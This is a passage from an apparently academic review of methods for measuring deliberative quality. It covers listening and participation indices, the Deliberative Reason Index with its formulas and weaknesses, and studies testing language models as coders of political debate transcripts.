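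Scudder's Listening Quality Index (LQI) combines several of these imperfect signs. It scores each listener separately for each speaker, so a group of *n* people who all speak has *n*(*n* − 1) scores, or six for a group of three. It also scores the listening of members who never speak, whereas DQI coders have nothing to score for them.

| Score | Name | What happened | Source of the deciding evidence |
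|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No listening | The listener reports never or rarely listening carefully to the speaker | Listener's survey |
| 1 | Failed | The listener reports listening but interrupts and silences the speaker | Coder |
| 2 | Passive | The listener lets the speaker talk but cannot recall any of it | Listener's survey |
| 3 | Attentive | The listener recalls at least one point but does not respond | Coder |
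| 4 | Active | The listener nods or asks the speaker to repeat something, but does not respond to the substance | Coder |
| 5 | Responsive | The listener responds to the substance, but the speaker rarely or never feels heard | Speaker's survey |
| 6 | Performative | The listener responds to the substance and the speaker feels heard | Speaker's survey |

The scale's tests come in order, and a listener who fails one cannot make up for it by passing a later one. The only exception is that a substantive response also counts as evidence of recall. "Performative" has a technical sense here and describes people who listen for its own sake, not for show.

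If Kim never answers Omar but can later recall his plan for people on low incomes, she scores 3 as his listener, although DQI coders would see no reply. Omar responded to Tom's point about the evening buses, so he can score 5 or 6, depending on whether Tom felt heard. Asking Tom also partly answers a wider criticism of the DQI. King argued in 2009 that deliberation is about people reaching an understanding with one another, so an evaluation should include participants' own perceptions and not rely on outside observers alone.

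The lowest and highest steps are the weakest parts of the scale. At the lowest, a modest person who reports "rarely" listening carefully scores 0 even after giving a detailed reply. At the highest, speakers may feel unheard only because they failed to persuade. Recall also partly tests memory and prior knowledge, as Scudder acknowledges. The LQI does not measure respect. It counts "I'm not going to listen to this" as a substantive response because the reply shows the person took in at least some of what the speaker said.

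Researchers cannot apply the full index to old transcripts, because three of its six tests rely on surveys taken right after the discussion. Each member answers three questions about every other member, which means six questions in a group of three but 27 in a group of ten. The index also needs some adjustment for text chats, where participants cannot silence a speaker by interrupting or see each other nod. Scudder's article is conceptual, so it does not show how consistently people would apply the scale.

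### Who speaks, and whose arguments count

The original DQI measures participation only by interruptions, so a debate in which one person does nearly all the talking can get a perfect score. The updated version counts how often members of different social groups speak and how many words they use. Stromer-Galley also counted contributions and words. Her groups produced between 159 and 353 thoughts each, and she took this range to suggest that some groups were more equal than others, but a group's total does not show how much each member contributed.

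Two common measures do show this. The variance is the average squared distance between each member's number of turns and the group's mean. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, compares every member with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*),

where *x*ᵢ is the number of turns that member *i* takes, *n* is the size of the group and *x̄* is the mean. It is 0 if everyone takes the same number of turns.

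| Turns by three members | Variance | Gini | Share of the busiest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 2.67 | 0.22 | 50% |
| 12, 14, 16 | 2.67 | 0.06 | 38% |
| 0, 0, 12 | 32 | 0.67 | 100% |

The first two groups have the same variance, but a gap of four turns matters much more in a short chat than in a long one. The variances that Parisi and colleagues reported for the charity groups are therefore comparable only if facilitated and unfacilitated groups took about the same number of turns. The Gini coefficient corrects for length but not for group size. Its maximum is (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 0.67 for three people and 0.90 for ten, so researchers should divide by that maximum before comparing groups of different sizes. The result also depends on whether researchers count turns or words. If three people take four turns each but write 20, 40 and 180 words, the Gini coefficient is 0 for turns and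 0.44 for words.

Members can speak equally often without having equal standing. In an experiment by Edana Beauvais, identical arguments carried less authority when they came from a character who appeared to be a woman. No analysis of the speaker's words could detect this, because the words were the same. Gerber's distinction between equality of participation and equality of consideration helps here. To measure consideration, coders record whether one social group's arguments receive a response from members of another. If women take half the turns in a group but the men respond only to each other, the group has equal participation but not equal consideration.

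Unequal speaking time need not lead to unequal influence, either. In Shaping Our Future, an online deliberative poll of young Americans in 2021, men spoke for 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, after allowing for race and education. Gender, race and education together explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in speaking time, however. Group opinion moved towards the initial views of the more advantaged members in only 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how advantage was defined, which is close to what one would expect if advantage made no difference.

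Social position can also affect DQI scores themselves. Politicians scored higher than citizens in several studies, including Mockler's 2022 study of structural inequality and the index. The index may favour a style of speech that politicians have practised. If politicians are instead better prepared, the index is measuring correctly, and the problem is that society distributes the means to prepare unequally. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, but researchers can at least check whether a gap between social groups shrinks when they count stories as well as formal arguments.

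### Different settings, different purposes

People also give reasons for different purposes. In a closed committee, a long justification may inform colleagues and change their minds. In a public debate between rival parties, the same speech may be meant for voters, with little expectation of persuading anyone in the chamber. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs cite Bächtiger and Parkinson's view that the time "for a grand, unified index of deliberative quality is over". They suggest judging parliamentary debates mainly by the quality of argument, because parliaments have to account for their decisions. In citizen forums, where one aim is to build civic spirit, respectful interaction may matter more.

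There is some evidence that the setting affects the scores. Lord and Tamvaki (2013), in *The politics of justification?*, added new indicators to the DQI and applied it to debates in the European Parliament. They found that institutional factors, members' personal characteristics and the type of issue all influenced the quality of debate, though the effect of issue type was not in the direction they had expected. Institutions are therefore hard to compare fairly, because they usually discuss different issues. In Ireland in 2016 and 2017, however, a citizens' assembly and a parliamentary committee both examined abortion in detail. *Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* compares the quality of the two debates. Because the subject and period were nearly the same, any difference is more likely to come from the institutions and the people in them.

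If researchers can choose which qualities matter in each setting, however, they can also choose the ones that happened to improve. They can guard against this by deciding before they collect the data. A researcher might reasonably give more weight to constructive politics in the five-minute charity chats than in an open-ended discussion, but not after seeing that it was the only score to rise.

### What "validated" means

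Many studies that measure online discussion use simpler indicators than the DQI, such as the presence of insults, disagreement or reasons. In *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue*, Gillespie and Goddard (2023) reviewed 67 empirical studies and identified 123 indicators. Some relied on human coders and others on word lists or machine learning. Gillespie and Goddard judged the indicators against six qualities of good dialogue in deliberative theory: civil, rational, constructive, equal, interactive and directed at the common good.

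The indicators had middling to low reliability and low criterion validity, meaning they agreed poorly with independent standards, such as experts' ratings of the same conversations or a result that good discussion ought to produce. Construct validity was high only for civility and rationality. These findings concern text indicators for online dialogue as a whole, so the better reliability figures for trained DQI coders still stand.

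An indicator described as "validated" may have been shown only to fit a theory. It can correspond well to a theorist's idea of civility even if different coders, or different versions of a program, score the same comment differently, and even if it doesn't match any outside evidence of a good conversation. Validating an indicator for civility also doesn't validate it for equality or interaction, which are often what a facilitator is supposed to improve.

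Low reliability may itself explain part of the low criterion validity, because random errors weaken correlations. If *r* is the true correlation between discussion quality and some outcome, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

*r* × √(reliability of the indicator × reliability of the outcome measure).

If two measures have a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.35. Measurement error also shrinks effects in experiments. If an indicator has a reliability of 0.6, a true effect of *d* = 0.40 will look like one of about 0.31, so a study that finds no effect with a noisy indicator is weak evidence that there was none. Larger samples can compensate for random errors, but not for bias. If coders tend to overrate long messages and one group of participants writes longer ones, that group will appear to deliberate better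 however many people take part.

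## Measuring whether a group's reasoning became more consistent

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is based on a survey that participants answer before and after the discussion, not on the transcript, as the DQI is. *Deliberative reason index* (Niemeyer and Veri, 2022) sets out the method, and *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) tests it on 19 forums. Researchers can therefore use the DRI whatever role an AI had, even if the group's members never addressed each other.

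The index measures whether people who see an issue similarly want similar policies, and people who see it differently want different ones. A group can therefore score well without agreeing on what to do.

### Agreeing about the disagreement

Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, describe complete, rational consensus as the most commonly cited outcome of deliberation and the most controversial. People with different values rarely reach it, and a group that insists on it may pressure its minority. Niemeyer and Dryzek propose a more modest goal, meta-consensus, which is a shared understanding of what the disagreement is about. People who reach it accept the same values as legitimate, the same beliefs as credible and the same options as worth considering.

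Suppose by the end of the bus discussion Tom accepts that fares keep some people from taking jobs, and Kim accepts that fares pay for the evening buses. They still disagree because Kim cares more about the jobs and Tom more about the evening service, but each can now explain the other's choice. The working paper *Intersubjective reasoning in political deliberation* (2019) describes this kind of shared understanding as a network of "if-then" relationships that connect considerations to preferences.

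If a group shares such a network, the more two members differ on the considerations, the more they should differ on the policies. The DRI measures this proportionality, which its designers call intersubjective consistency. This consistency is indirect evidence of meta-consensus, because the survey has no question about whether people find each other's reasons legitimate.

### From a survey to a score

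In Far North Queensland, a citizens' jury of 12 people spent four days on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest. Before and after, each juror arranged a set of statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". One statement said that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs, and another said that everyone in Queensland was better off for having such a road. Surveys of this kind usually contain 20 to 40 statements taken from public debate, covering values and attitudes as well as facts. The jurors also ranked five policies, which ranged from laying bitumen on the road to closing it and restoring the land.

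The researchers then compared all 66 pairs of jurors, calculating one correlation for each pair's rankings of the statements and another for their rankings of the policies. A correlation of 1 means that two jurors ranked everything in the same order, 0 means that their rankings are unrelated, and −1 means that one ranking reverses the other. A pair with 0.4 on both is perfectly consistent, although the two jurors agree only moderately. If a pair has 0.8 on the statements and −0.2 on the policies, the jurors see the issue in much the same way but prefer different policies, for reasons the survey doesn't explain.

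Consistent pairs of people lie on the diagonal of a graph with agreement on considerations along the bottom and agreement on policies up the side. Niemeyer and colleagues measure how far each pair lies from the diagonal, average the distances for each person, and then average across the group. Before the jury met, most pairs lay well off the diagonal because the jurors agreed more about the considerations than about the policies, which the researchers blame on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. The group's DRI rose from −0.07 before the jury met to 0.49 afterwards.

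Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

DRI = 1 − (2/*N*) Σ |*c*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢⱼ|,

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between persons *i* and *j* on considerations, *p*ᵢⱼ is their correlation on policies, and *N* is the number of pairs. This fits the original description, since a pair's distance from the diagonal is |*c* − *p*| / √2 and so differs from the term in the formula only by a constant.

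Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but the formula allows scores below −1. If two people agree completely on the considerations but rank the policies in opposite orders, their correlations are 1 and −1, which differ by 2, so they score 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. The minimum is higher in larger groups, because three people cannot all rank the policies in opposite orders to one another. If three people agree on every consideration but rank three policies ABC, BCA and CAB, each pair has a policy correlation of −0.5 and the group scores −2.

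Removing the factor of 2 would give a range from −1 to 1, but the designers probably did not intend that. Random answers to a survey like the Bloomfield one would then score above 0.5, whereas Niemeyer and colleagues say random patterns score close to 0. They also say the working range is 0 to 1 in most cases, so the error matters little for published scores.

Even with the factor of 2, random answers do not always score 0. Correlations between random rankings of *k* options have a standard deviation of 1/√(*k* − 1), so they vary widely when the list is short. With 30 statements, random answers would score about 0.1 on average if there were five policies and about 0.4 if there were ten. A DRI of 0.3 could therefore indicate shared reasoning in one survey but be no better than chance in another. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that scores are strictly comparable only between groups that took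 the same survey.

The software manual *deliberr* by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026) describes a test that helps with this problem. The test permutes the data thousands of times and reports how often chance produces a DRI at least as high as the observed one. The software offers an "original" and an "adjusted" formula and uses the adjusted one by default, so researchers should report which they used.

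### Three groups compared

| Group of three | Agreement on considerations and on policies | Mean difference | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed views | (0.8, 0.6), (−0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3) | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Same policy, unrelated reasons | (0.1, 1.0) for every pair | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| Identical members | (1.0, 1.0) for every pair | 0 | 1.00 |

In the group with mixed views, the pair at (0.3, 0.3) agrees on little but is perfectly consistent. The pair at (0.8, 0.6) agrees much more but lowers the group's score by 0.13.

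The group that agrees on policy scores −0.80, far below the lowest score in the 19 forums, the Bloomfield jury's −0.07. Members of the group that agrees on policy might all want free buses, one to help the climate, another to help people on low incomes, and the third to bring shoppers into town. The DRI's designers see this as a failure to build a shared understanding. But some political philosophers think it is fine for people to accept a decision for different reasons, as long as each reason is one that others can respect. Political coalitions often work this way, and a low DRI doesn't necessarily mean that their members reasoned badly.

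Identical members score a perfect 1.00 before anyone has spoken. This is a practical problem for AI research, since copies of one language model may give nearly the same answers. Flechtner therefore reports the average distance between members' answers next to the DRI:

*D* = (1/*N*) Σ √(Σₖ (*x*ᵢₖ − *x*ⱼₖ)²),

where *x*ᵢₖ is person *i*'s standardised answer to question *k*. *D* is 0 when everyone answers identically. In 12 human citizens' assemblies it averaged 18.8 before discussion and 17.6 afterwards, whereas groups of language models started at only about 6.5. Distances also grow with the length of the survey. Two people who differ by one unit on every question are 5 apart after 25 questions and 10 apart after 100, so *D* is comparable only between groups that took the same survey.

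A diversity measure does not detect the opposite problem, in which a group is split between two parties whose members all follow the party line. Pairs from the same party are at (1, 1) and pairs from different parties at (−1, −1), so the DRI is again 1.00 and *D* is large, even if nobody has considered anything the other side said. Since the DRI cannot rise above 1.00, comparing scores from before and after the discussion would also reveal nothing about its quality.

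### Evidence from human forums

Niemeyer and colleagues included all 19 forums for which they had suitable data. Ordinary citizens took part in 17 and stakeholders in the other two. The forums lasted one to four days, and all took place in Western countries.

The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums. If rises and falls were equally likely, 16 or more rises would occur only about 0.2% of the time. In a statistical model that allows for differences between forums, scores rose by an average of 0.113, from about 0.32. The results cover only 387 of the 722 participants, and the missing participants may have been less engaged.

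Two studies also surveyed people who did not deliberate.

| Group | People | DRI before | DRI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala: no deliberation | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Uppsala: briefing on how to deliberate | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala: group building and mindfulness training | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Genome editing: no deliberation | 19 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Genome editing: citizens' jury | 17 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

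The Uppsala groups provide good evidence that something about the forums raised the score. The evidence on genome editing is weaker, because the two groups finished almost level and the jury's larger improvement was largely due to its lower starting score. In the other forums, part of the rise could come from reading the briefing material or taking the survey twice. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that information alone can raise the DRI somewhat, though they found that formal deliberation had at least as strong an effect.

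The forums that improved most tended to spend time on group building at the start, especially by having participants write their own rules for the discussion. Each step up a five-level scale of group building was associated with a DRI about 0.08 higher. Longer forums did not score higher. The forums also differed in other ways, so these comparisons do not establish what caused the improvement.

Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, added three Swiss forums, for a total of 22 forums and 427 people. The average effect was 0.89 on Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. The DRI rose significantly in 14 forums and fell significantly in one. The effects varied so much that about one such forum in eight would make its participants less consistent, if the effects follow a bell curve. The 0.89 can't be compared directly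 with the 0.31 that Li and colleagues found with the DQI, because the two figures measure different things and come from very different designs.

Voting and the presence of stakeholders often coincided with weak or negative effects. In the Italian municipality of Valsamoggia, where the DRI fell from 0.36 to 0.31, an improvised vote pushed participants into fixed positions. But none of the 22 forums combined voting with strong group building, so it is unclear whether voting harms a well-prepared group.

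Most of this evidence comes from the index's own designers. Niemeyer and Veri wrote or co-wrote both the 19-forum study and its extension, and Veri is also an author of the software. Independent replication would make the results more convincing.

### Other reasons for a rising score

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that mere conformity would lower the DRI, because people would converge on a policy without converging on considerations. This is true only if participants already agree on policies at least as much as on considerations. Many forums, including the Bloomfield jury, began with more agreement on considerations than on policies.

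A pair at (0.6, 0.1) would score 0 on its own. If both people go along with a confident speaker and their agreement on policies rises to 0.6, the pair moves onto the diagonal and scores 1. Conformity lowers the score only if it pushes their agreement on policies above 0.6, and the score falls to 0.2 if they agree completely. A facilitator that steers people towards a compromise could raise the DRI in the same way, without improving anyone's reasoning.

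Niemeyer and colleagues have two better replies. Participants answer the survey in private, so they gain nothing socially by conforming. And in forums such as Uppsala, pairs who still disagreed about both considerations and policies also moved towards the diagonal, which a general drift towards agreement would not explain. These replies make it less likely that conformity is the full explanation, but people may adopt a view because someone sounded confident and still hold it in private.

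The DRI can also rise because people leave. In one forum on climate change, the most sceptical participants saw that their views would not prevail and walked out, and the DRI rose afterwards. Researchers should compare the same people before and after, and report who dropped out and what they thought.

The DRI also does not show whether people chose policies that fit their reasons or adopted reasons that fit their policies. Looking at the two correlations separately helps a little. Flechtner reports that in human assemblies on three topics, agreement on policies rose by 0.104 and agreement on considerations by 0.077. He takes this to mean that people adjusted their preferences to the considerations they shared. That is plausible, but the same averages could arise if some people did the reverse.

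The DRI is noisy in small groups. Suppose three people rank five policies identically but agree only moderately on considerations. If one of them swaps two neighbouring policies, that person's policy correlation with each of the others drops from 1.0 to 0.9. The group's DRI then rises by 0.13, more than the average gain from a forum lasting several days. Many AI experiments use groups of three, so they would need many groups to distinguish a real change in the average DRI from noise.

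### When a shared rule looks inconsistent

Proportionality is also a questionable standard for some kinds of reasoning. Suppose everyone in a group agrees that the city should make buses free only if it can afford to and more people would then ride them. Tom thinks the city can afford it but few more people would ride. Ines thinks many more people would ride but the city can't afford it. Both conclude that the fares should stay.

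Tom and Ines apply the same rule and could easily explain each other's view, so they have meta-consensus. Yet their correlation is −1 on these two considerations and 1 on the policies. As a pair they would score −3, the lowest possible DRI. A real survey would have many more statements, which would make the score less extreme, but the problem remains wherever a policy depends on several conditions at once.

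A third member, Omar, thinks that both conditions hold and wants free buses. Two of the three believe the city can afford them, and two believe more people would ride, but two oppose the policy. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) discuss paradoxical cases like this, in which a group can vote coherently on its reasons or on its outcomes but not on both. The DRI compares individuals with each other, so even a high score does not guarantee that the majority's reasons support the majority's decision.

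### Choosing the statements

The result also depends on which statements the survey includes. If Tom drives a bus and fears for his job, but no statement mentions jobs, he could agree with Kim on every statement and still rank the policies in the opposite order. They would then count as inconsistent under the DRI. Statements that almost everyone accepts, such as "buses should be safe", increase agreement on considerations for nearly every pair but do not help anyone choose between policies. They can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on how the pairs' agreement on considerations otherwise compares with their agreement on policies.

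To avoid such gaps, researchers usually interview people, analyse media coverage and consult stakeholders before writing a survey. This takes a lot of work, which they have to repeat for each topic. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, tried to automate most of it for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs, which brought together 100 randomly selected people between November 2024 and March 2025.

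Flechtner started with a large collection of news articles selected by keyword. A language model wrote "anchor statements" for the debate as a whole and for seven subtopics, such as hospital planning and the burden of costs on households. A second, multilingual model turned the articles and anchor statements into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. He used the angle between two vectors to judge how closely an article matched a subtopic. He then gave the most relevant articles to a language model, which drafted considerations and policy options, and people made the final selection.

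To check the method, Flechtner also applied it to food policy and compared the results with a survey that researchers had written for a Swiss citizens' assembly in 2022. This comparison is a sensible test of whether the method can replace manual work, but it is weaker evidence that the statements are complete, because the earlier survey may have had gaps too.

Automation lets researchers draw on far more text than a few analysts could read, and it could help them build surveys on different topics in a more similar way. But news articles overrepresent people who get into the news. A bus driver's worry about losing his job might come up in the first interview but never appear in the press. The language model could also leave out unusual views when it condenses many articles into a few dozen statements. A few interviews with people the media rarely quote would be a simple way to find out what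 is missing. It would help to do them before the first survey, because adding a statement afterwards would make the two DRI scores incomparable.

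## Using language models to score transcripts

Coding a debate by hand is slow and expensive. *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (Bosley, 2024) reports that a single debate can take several weeks, and estimates that an expert coder costs about $10 per speech. Hand-coded datasets therefore tend to be small, and *Scaling up Discourse Quality Annotation for Political Science* (Falk and Lapesa, 2022) adds that some codes are very rare in them. Language models are much cheaper. Bosley tested seven on the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), with many versions of the prompt, for about $500 in total. The saving is useful only if a model's scores mean the same thing as a trained person's.

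### From transcript to score

Researchers first divide the transcript into pieces. Li and colleagues used single messages, and Bosley used whole speeches. Shizgal and colleagues used segments of up to 1,500 words, because half the turns in their committee meetings had ten words or fewer. Longer pieces give the model more context, but the DQI's rules are meant for one speaker at a time. Shizgal and colleagues' segments average about 50 turns, so one positive remark about a group, or two complete justifications, can give everyone in the segment the top code.

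The model then labels each piece as relevant or irrelevant. In the bus discussion, it should keep Kim's "Buses should just be free" and discard a remark about the weather. Mistakes at this step can distort the average, because wrongly discarding a group's weakest messages raises its score.

Bosley's prompt contained the theory behind the DQI, the coding rules, some speeches that experts had already coded, the first 500 characters of up to four preceding speeches, and the first 3,000 characters (roughly 500 words) of the speech to be scored. The preceding speeches are necessary because a model can't score whether Omar answered Tom unless the prompt includes what Tom wrote. Bosley shortened the speeches to save space, so if a member of Congress acknowledged an opponent's point late in a long speech, the score couldn't reflect it.

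Liu (2026) used two prompts in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft. In the first, Liu asked the model to turn a coding rule into five to seven steps. In the second, Liu asked it to follow those steps, write a short rationale before giving a code, and choose the lower of two neighbouring codes when unsure. Liu also instructed the model in the second prompt to ignore length, fluency, party and the speaker's identity, but it may still be influenced by length.

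Models may give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers usually run them several times. Liu ran four models five times each, took the median code for each model, and then took the median of those four. If one model's five runs gave Omar 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2 for level of justification, its code would be 3. Li and colleagues used three runs, kept a message if most runs coded it as relevant, and averaged the codes. Repetition reduces random errors, but a model that misapplies a rule will probably do so every time. Researchers have to compare the model's codes with human coders' codes to find these errors.

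### How much examples help

Bosley used about 1,000 speeches from the US Congress that experts had coded with the DQI. He kept 20% for testing and drew examples for the prompt from the rest. His main measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's code and the expert's. If the model gives Omar a 2 and the expert gave him a 3, the error is 1.

With no examples, GPT-4o had an average error of about 0.67, and Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek Coder 2 had errors of just under 1. With 25 to 50 examples, the errors fell to around 0.5, and further examples helped little. In the published version, Bosley (2025) tested models from OpenAI and Google and again found that the gains levelled off at about 25 to 50 examples. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the DQI in a new setting, because hand-coding 50 examples is manageable, though they would need to code more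 messages to test the model's scores.

Bosley concluded that the models performed about as well as human coders. In the draft, this conclusion depends on assuming that a good human coder is off by 1 on average, which is too generous. Respect toward groups is scored from 0 to 2, so a program that gave every speech a 1 would never be off by more than 1. The three models' codes matched the experts' exactly in 64% to 68% of cases. The two coders of the Commons debate on women's issues agreed on 91.5% of their judgements, though most of their scales had fewer levels. The published version uses standard reliability measures, which are a better basis for the comparison.

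The errors varied a lot by category. They were close to zero for participation, but almost every speaker in a parliament gets the same participation code. For respect toward counterarguments, DeepSeek Coder 2 still had an error of about 0.9 with around 20 examples. Surprisingly, more examples increased the error on level of justification for every main model except GPT-4o. Perhaps this is because models learn from the wording of examples, and two speeches that both deserve a 2 may have no wording in common.

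The models may also have seen some of the experts' codes in training, because the codes were once on a public website. Liu avoided this problem by having people code new material. His models matched the lead coder's codes 58% of the time for both speeches from 2025 and older ones, so there was no sign that familiarity with the older debates helped.

### AQuA and its twenty qualities

AQuA scores online comments automatically, using a model trained for the task instead of prompts. In *AQuA*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024) added 20 small modules, called adapters, to multilingual BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained the adapters on 8,495 German Facebook comments that trained coders had rated. Each adapter predicts one quality, such as justification or sarcasm, on a scale from 0 to 3.

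To combine the qualities, they used a second set of ratings by non-experts. For each of about 1,740 comments, nine crowd workers judged whether it enriched the discussion, and the majority decided. The weight *w*ₖ of a quality is the correlation between the experts' ratings for that quality and the crowd's verdicts. If *f*ₖ is the adapter's prediction, the raw score is

*s* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*f*ₖ,

which is then rescaled to run from 0 to 5:

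AQuA = 5(*s* − *s*ₘᵢₙ) / (*s*ₘₐₓ − *s*ₘᵢₙ).

The table gives some of the weights and each adapter's F1 score. F1 combines the share of a program's assigned codes that are correct and the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Quality | Weight | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a solution | 0.395 | 0.79 |
| Justifies a statement | 0.290 | 0.69 |
| Refers to another user's personal characteristics | 0.211 | 0.92 |
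| Is relevant to the topic | 0.209 | 0.37 |
| Expresses respect or thanks | 0.007 | 0.90 |
| Refers to the content of other comments | −0.028 | 0.81 |
| Insults someone | −0.059 | 0.87 |
| Asks a genuine question | −0.073 | 0.87 |
| Is sarcastic | −0.152 | 0.48 |

This method gives ordinary readers a say in what counts as quality, and some of the results are sensible, such as readers valuing reasons and proposals and disliking sarcasm. But a rare quality tends to have a small correlation even if readers care about it a great deal. About 96% of the comments contained no insult, so a clear insult lowers the AQuA score by only 0.13 points. Omar would lose slightly more, 0.15 points, for engaging with Tom's argument by referring clearly to him and to the content of his comment.

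The large positive weight for personal references is even less reliable. Experts had rated only 178 of the comments for that quality and found it in just one. Behrendt and colleagues call the weight surprising, but it is probably due to chance features of that comment.

The F1 scores also need careful interpretation. Sarcasm is hard to detect because speakers mean the opposite of what they say, and the low score for relevance matters because relevance has a large weight. Some of the high scores are easy to get. The adapter for greetings and farewells has an F1 of 0.97, but 99% of the crowd-rated comments contained neither, so a program that labeled every comment "absent" would do about as well.

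When Behrendt and colleagues applied AQuA to the Europolis discussions, the three lowest-scoring contributions were all questions. One thanked a speaker and invited another participant to take her turn. The original DQI leaves such questions out, but AQuA gives them low scores, so a facilitator who asks good questions would lower the group's average. *Supporting Online Discussions* uses the same score to pick out high-quality comments on a live participation platform, where it could miss the questions that keep a discussion going.

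Researchers can avoid this by having the model assess other qualities. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) describes GPT-4 prompts for judging whether a statement gives a justification, adds something new, expands the conversation and allows others to expand it further. The question about people who rarely use buses would score well on the last two criteria.

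### Six models and 100 committee meetings

Shizgal and colleagues tested AI coders on 100 Hebrew transcripts from committees of the Israeli parliament. Six models scored each of the 700 segments: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B, GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DictaLM 3, which specialises in Hebrew. They call the result the Computational Discourse Quality Index, or C-DQI. If *y*ᵢⱼ is a model's score for segment *i* in category *j*, with *n* segments and *m* categories, then

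C-DQI = (1/*m*) Σⱼ [(1/*n*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢⱼ].

This is a plain average, in which a final segment of 45 words counts as much as a full one of 1,500.

The researchers compared the original DQI with codebooks that Google's Gemini wrote for the study. Gemini based one codebook on academic literature, others on ten transcripts, and another on both. For each codebook, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement among the six models.

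| Codebook | Average alpha | Highest category | Lowest category | Correlation with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DQI | 0.40 | Respect toward groups, 0.60 | Level of justification, 0.08 | 0.59 |
| From literature | 0.49 | Respect and civility, 0.79 | Level of justification, 0.20 | 0.66 |
| From transcripts (English prompt) | 0.57 | Procedural decorum, 0.83 | Emotional regulation, 0.15 | 0.62 |
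| From both | 0.46 | Civility and conflict management, 0.69 | Moderator efficacy, 0.22 | 0.61 |

The models' scores agreed most on features that are directly visible in the text. Decorum, for example, involves waiting one's turn and not shouting, and the transcripts mark interruptions with dashes. The level of justification is less visible because it depends on the link between a reason and a demand, which the speaker may leave unstated.

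This is probably not the only reason alpha was 0.08. If most 50-turn segments contain two complete justifications somewhere, most transcripts will score near the top, and alpha is low when scores hardly vary. The models might agree more on single speeches. Shizgal and colleagues acknowledge that large segments can add noise.

They conclude that the codebooks based on transcripts are more reliable than the others and about as valid. But those codebooks have no category for level of justification, so part of their higher agreement comes from leaving out the quality that is hardest for models to score. A researcher who always chose the codebook with the highest agreement could end up measuring politeness and missing how well participants justify their claims.

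### What the proxy shows

The last column of the table is a check on validity. GPT-6-luna, which was not one of the six coders, rated each of the 36,341 exchanges (runs of three consecutive turns) as good or poor deliberation. A transcript's proxy score is the share of its exchanges rated good. The correlations compare how the C-DQI and the proxy scores rank the 100 transcripts.

Two human coders first rated 162 exchanges, with an alpha of 0.79. The researchers dropped the 14 on which the coders disagreed, which were probably the hardest, and kept 50 of the others for a final test. GPT-6-luna rated 82% of those correctly. Always answering "poor" would have been right 72% of the time, because 36 of the 50 were poor, and that figure is within the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy (about 69% to 90%). The model's lead looks larger on macro F1, which gives good and poor exchanges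 equal weight. It scored 77%, while always answering "poor" would have scored 42%.

A larger test would give a more precise figure but would not fix the main problem, which is that the proxy and the C-DQI measure much the same thing. The proxy prompt instructs GPT-6-luna to look for reasons and respect, to treat interruptions as a sign of disrespect and, when a speaker makes a claim, to judge "only the manner of its presentation". A noisy meeting would therefore get a low score from both measures, and a meeting full of courteous but mistaken arguments could get a high score from both. The correlations show that two ways of asking language models about reasons and respect give fairly similar rankings, but they are not independent evidence that high-scoring committees deliberated well.

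The study does provide good evidence for averaging scores from several models. With the original DQI, the six models' scores each correlated with the proxy at 0.41 to 0.55, while their average correlated at 0.59.

### When human coders disagree

Liu compared his four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, with two human coders. All six scored 200 short speeches from House of Commons debates about public safety, in three DQI categories. Liu was the lead coder and had written the codebook.

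He mainly used Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and stays stable when nearly all the codes are the same. He had planned to use kappa, which can fall close to zero in that situation even if coders rarely disagree. The table shows AC1 first and weighted kappa second.

| Category | Two humans | Models and lead coder | Models and second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 / 0.12 | 0.74 / 0.10 | 0.87 / 0.57 |
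| Respect toward groups | 0.94 / 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.23 | 0.93 / 0.40 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.10 | 0.76 / 0.17 |

Liu decided in advance that the models could replace a human coder if their agreement with the lead coder was within 0.10 of the agreement between the two humans. The models passed in all three categories. This result is fairly convincing for respect toward groups, where everyone agreed that about nine speeches in ten deserved the middle code. It means very little for counterarguments, because the humans hardly agreed with each other. The lead coder gave the top code to 95 speeches, and the second coder gave it to two.

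Human coders can agree more closely than the thesis's two coders did. The coders of the 1998 Commons debate reached a kappa of about 0.6 for both justification and counterarguments. They were experts, and the speeches they coded varied more, but the difference in agreement is large enough that matching the thesis's coders is a low standard.

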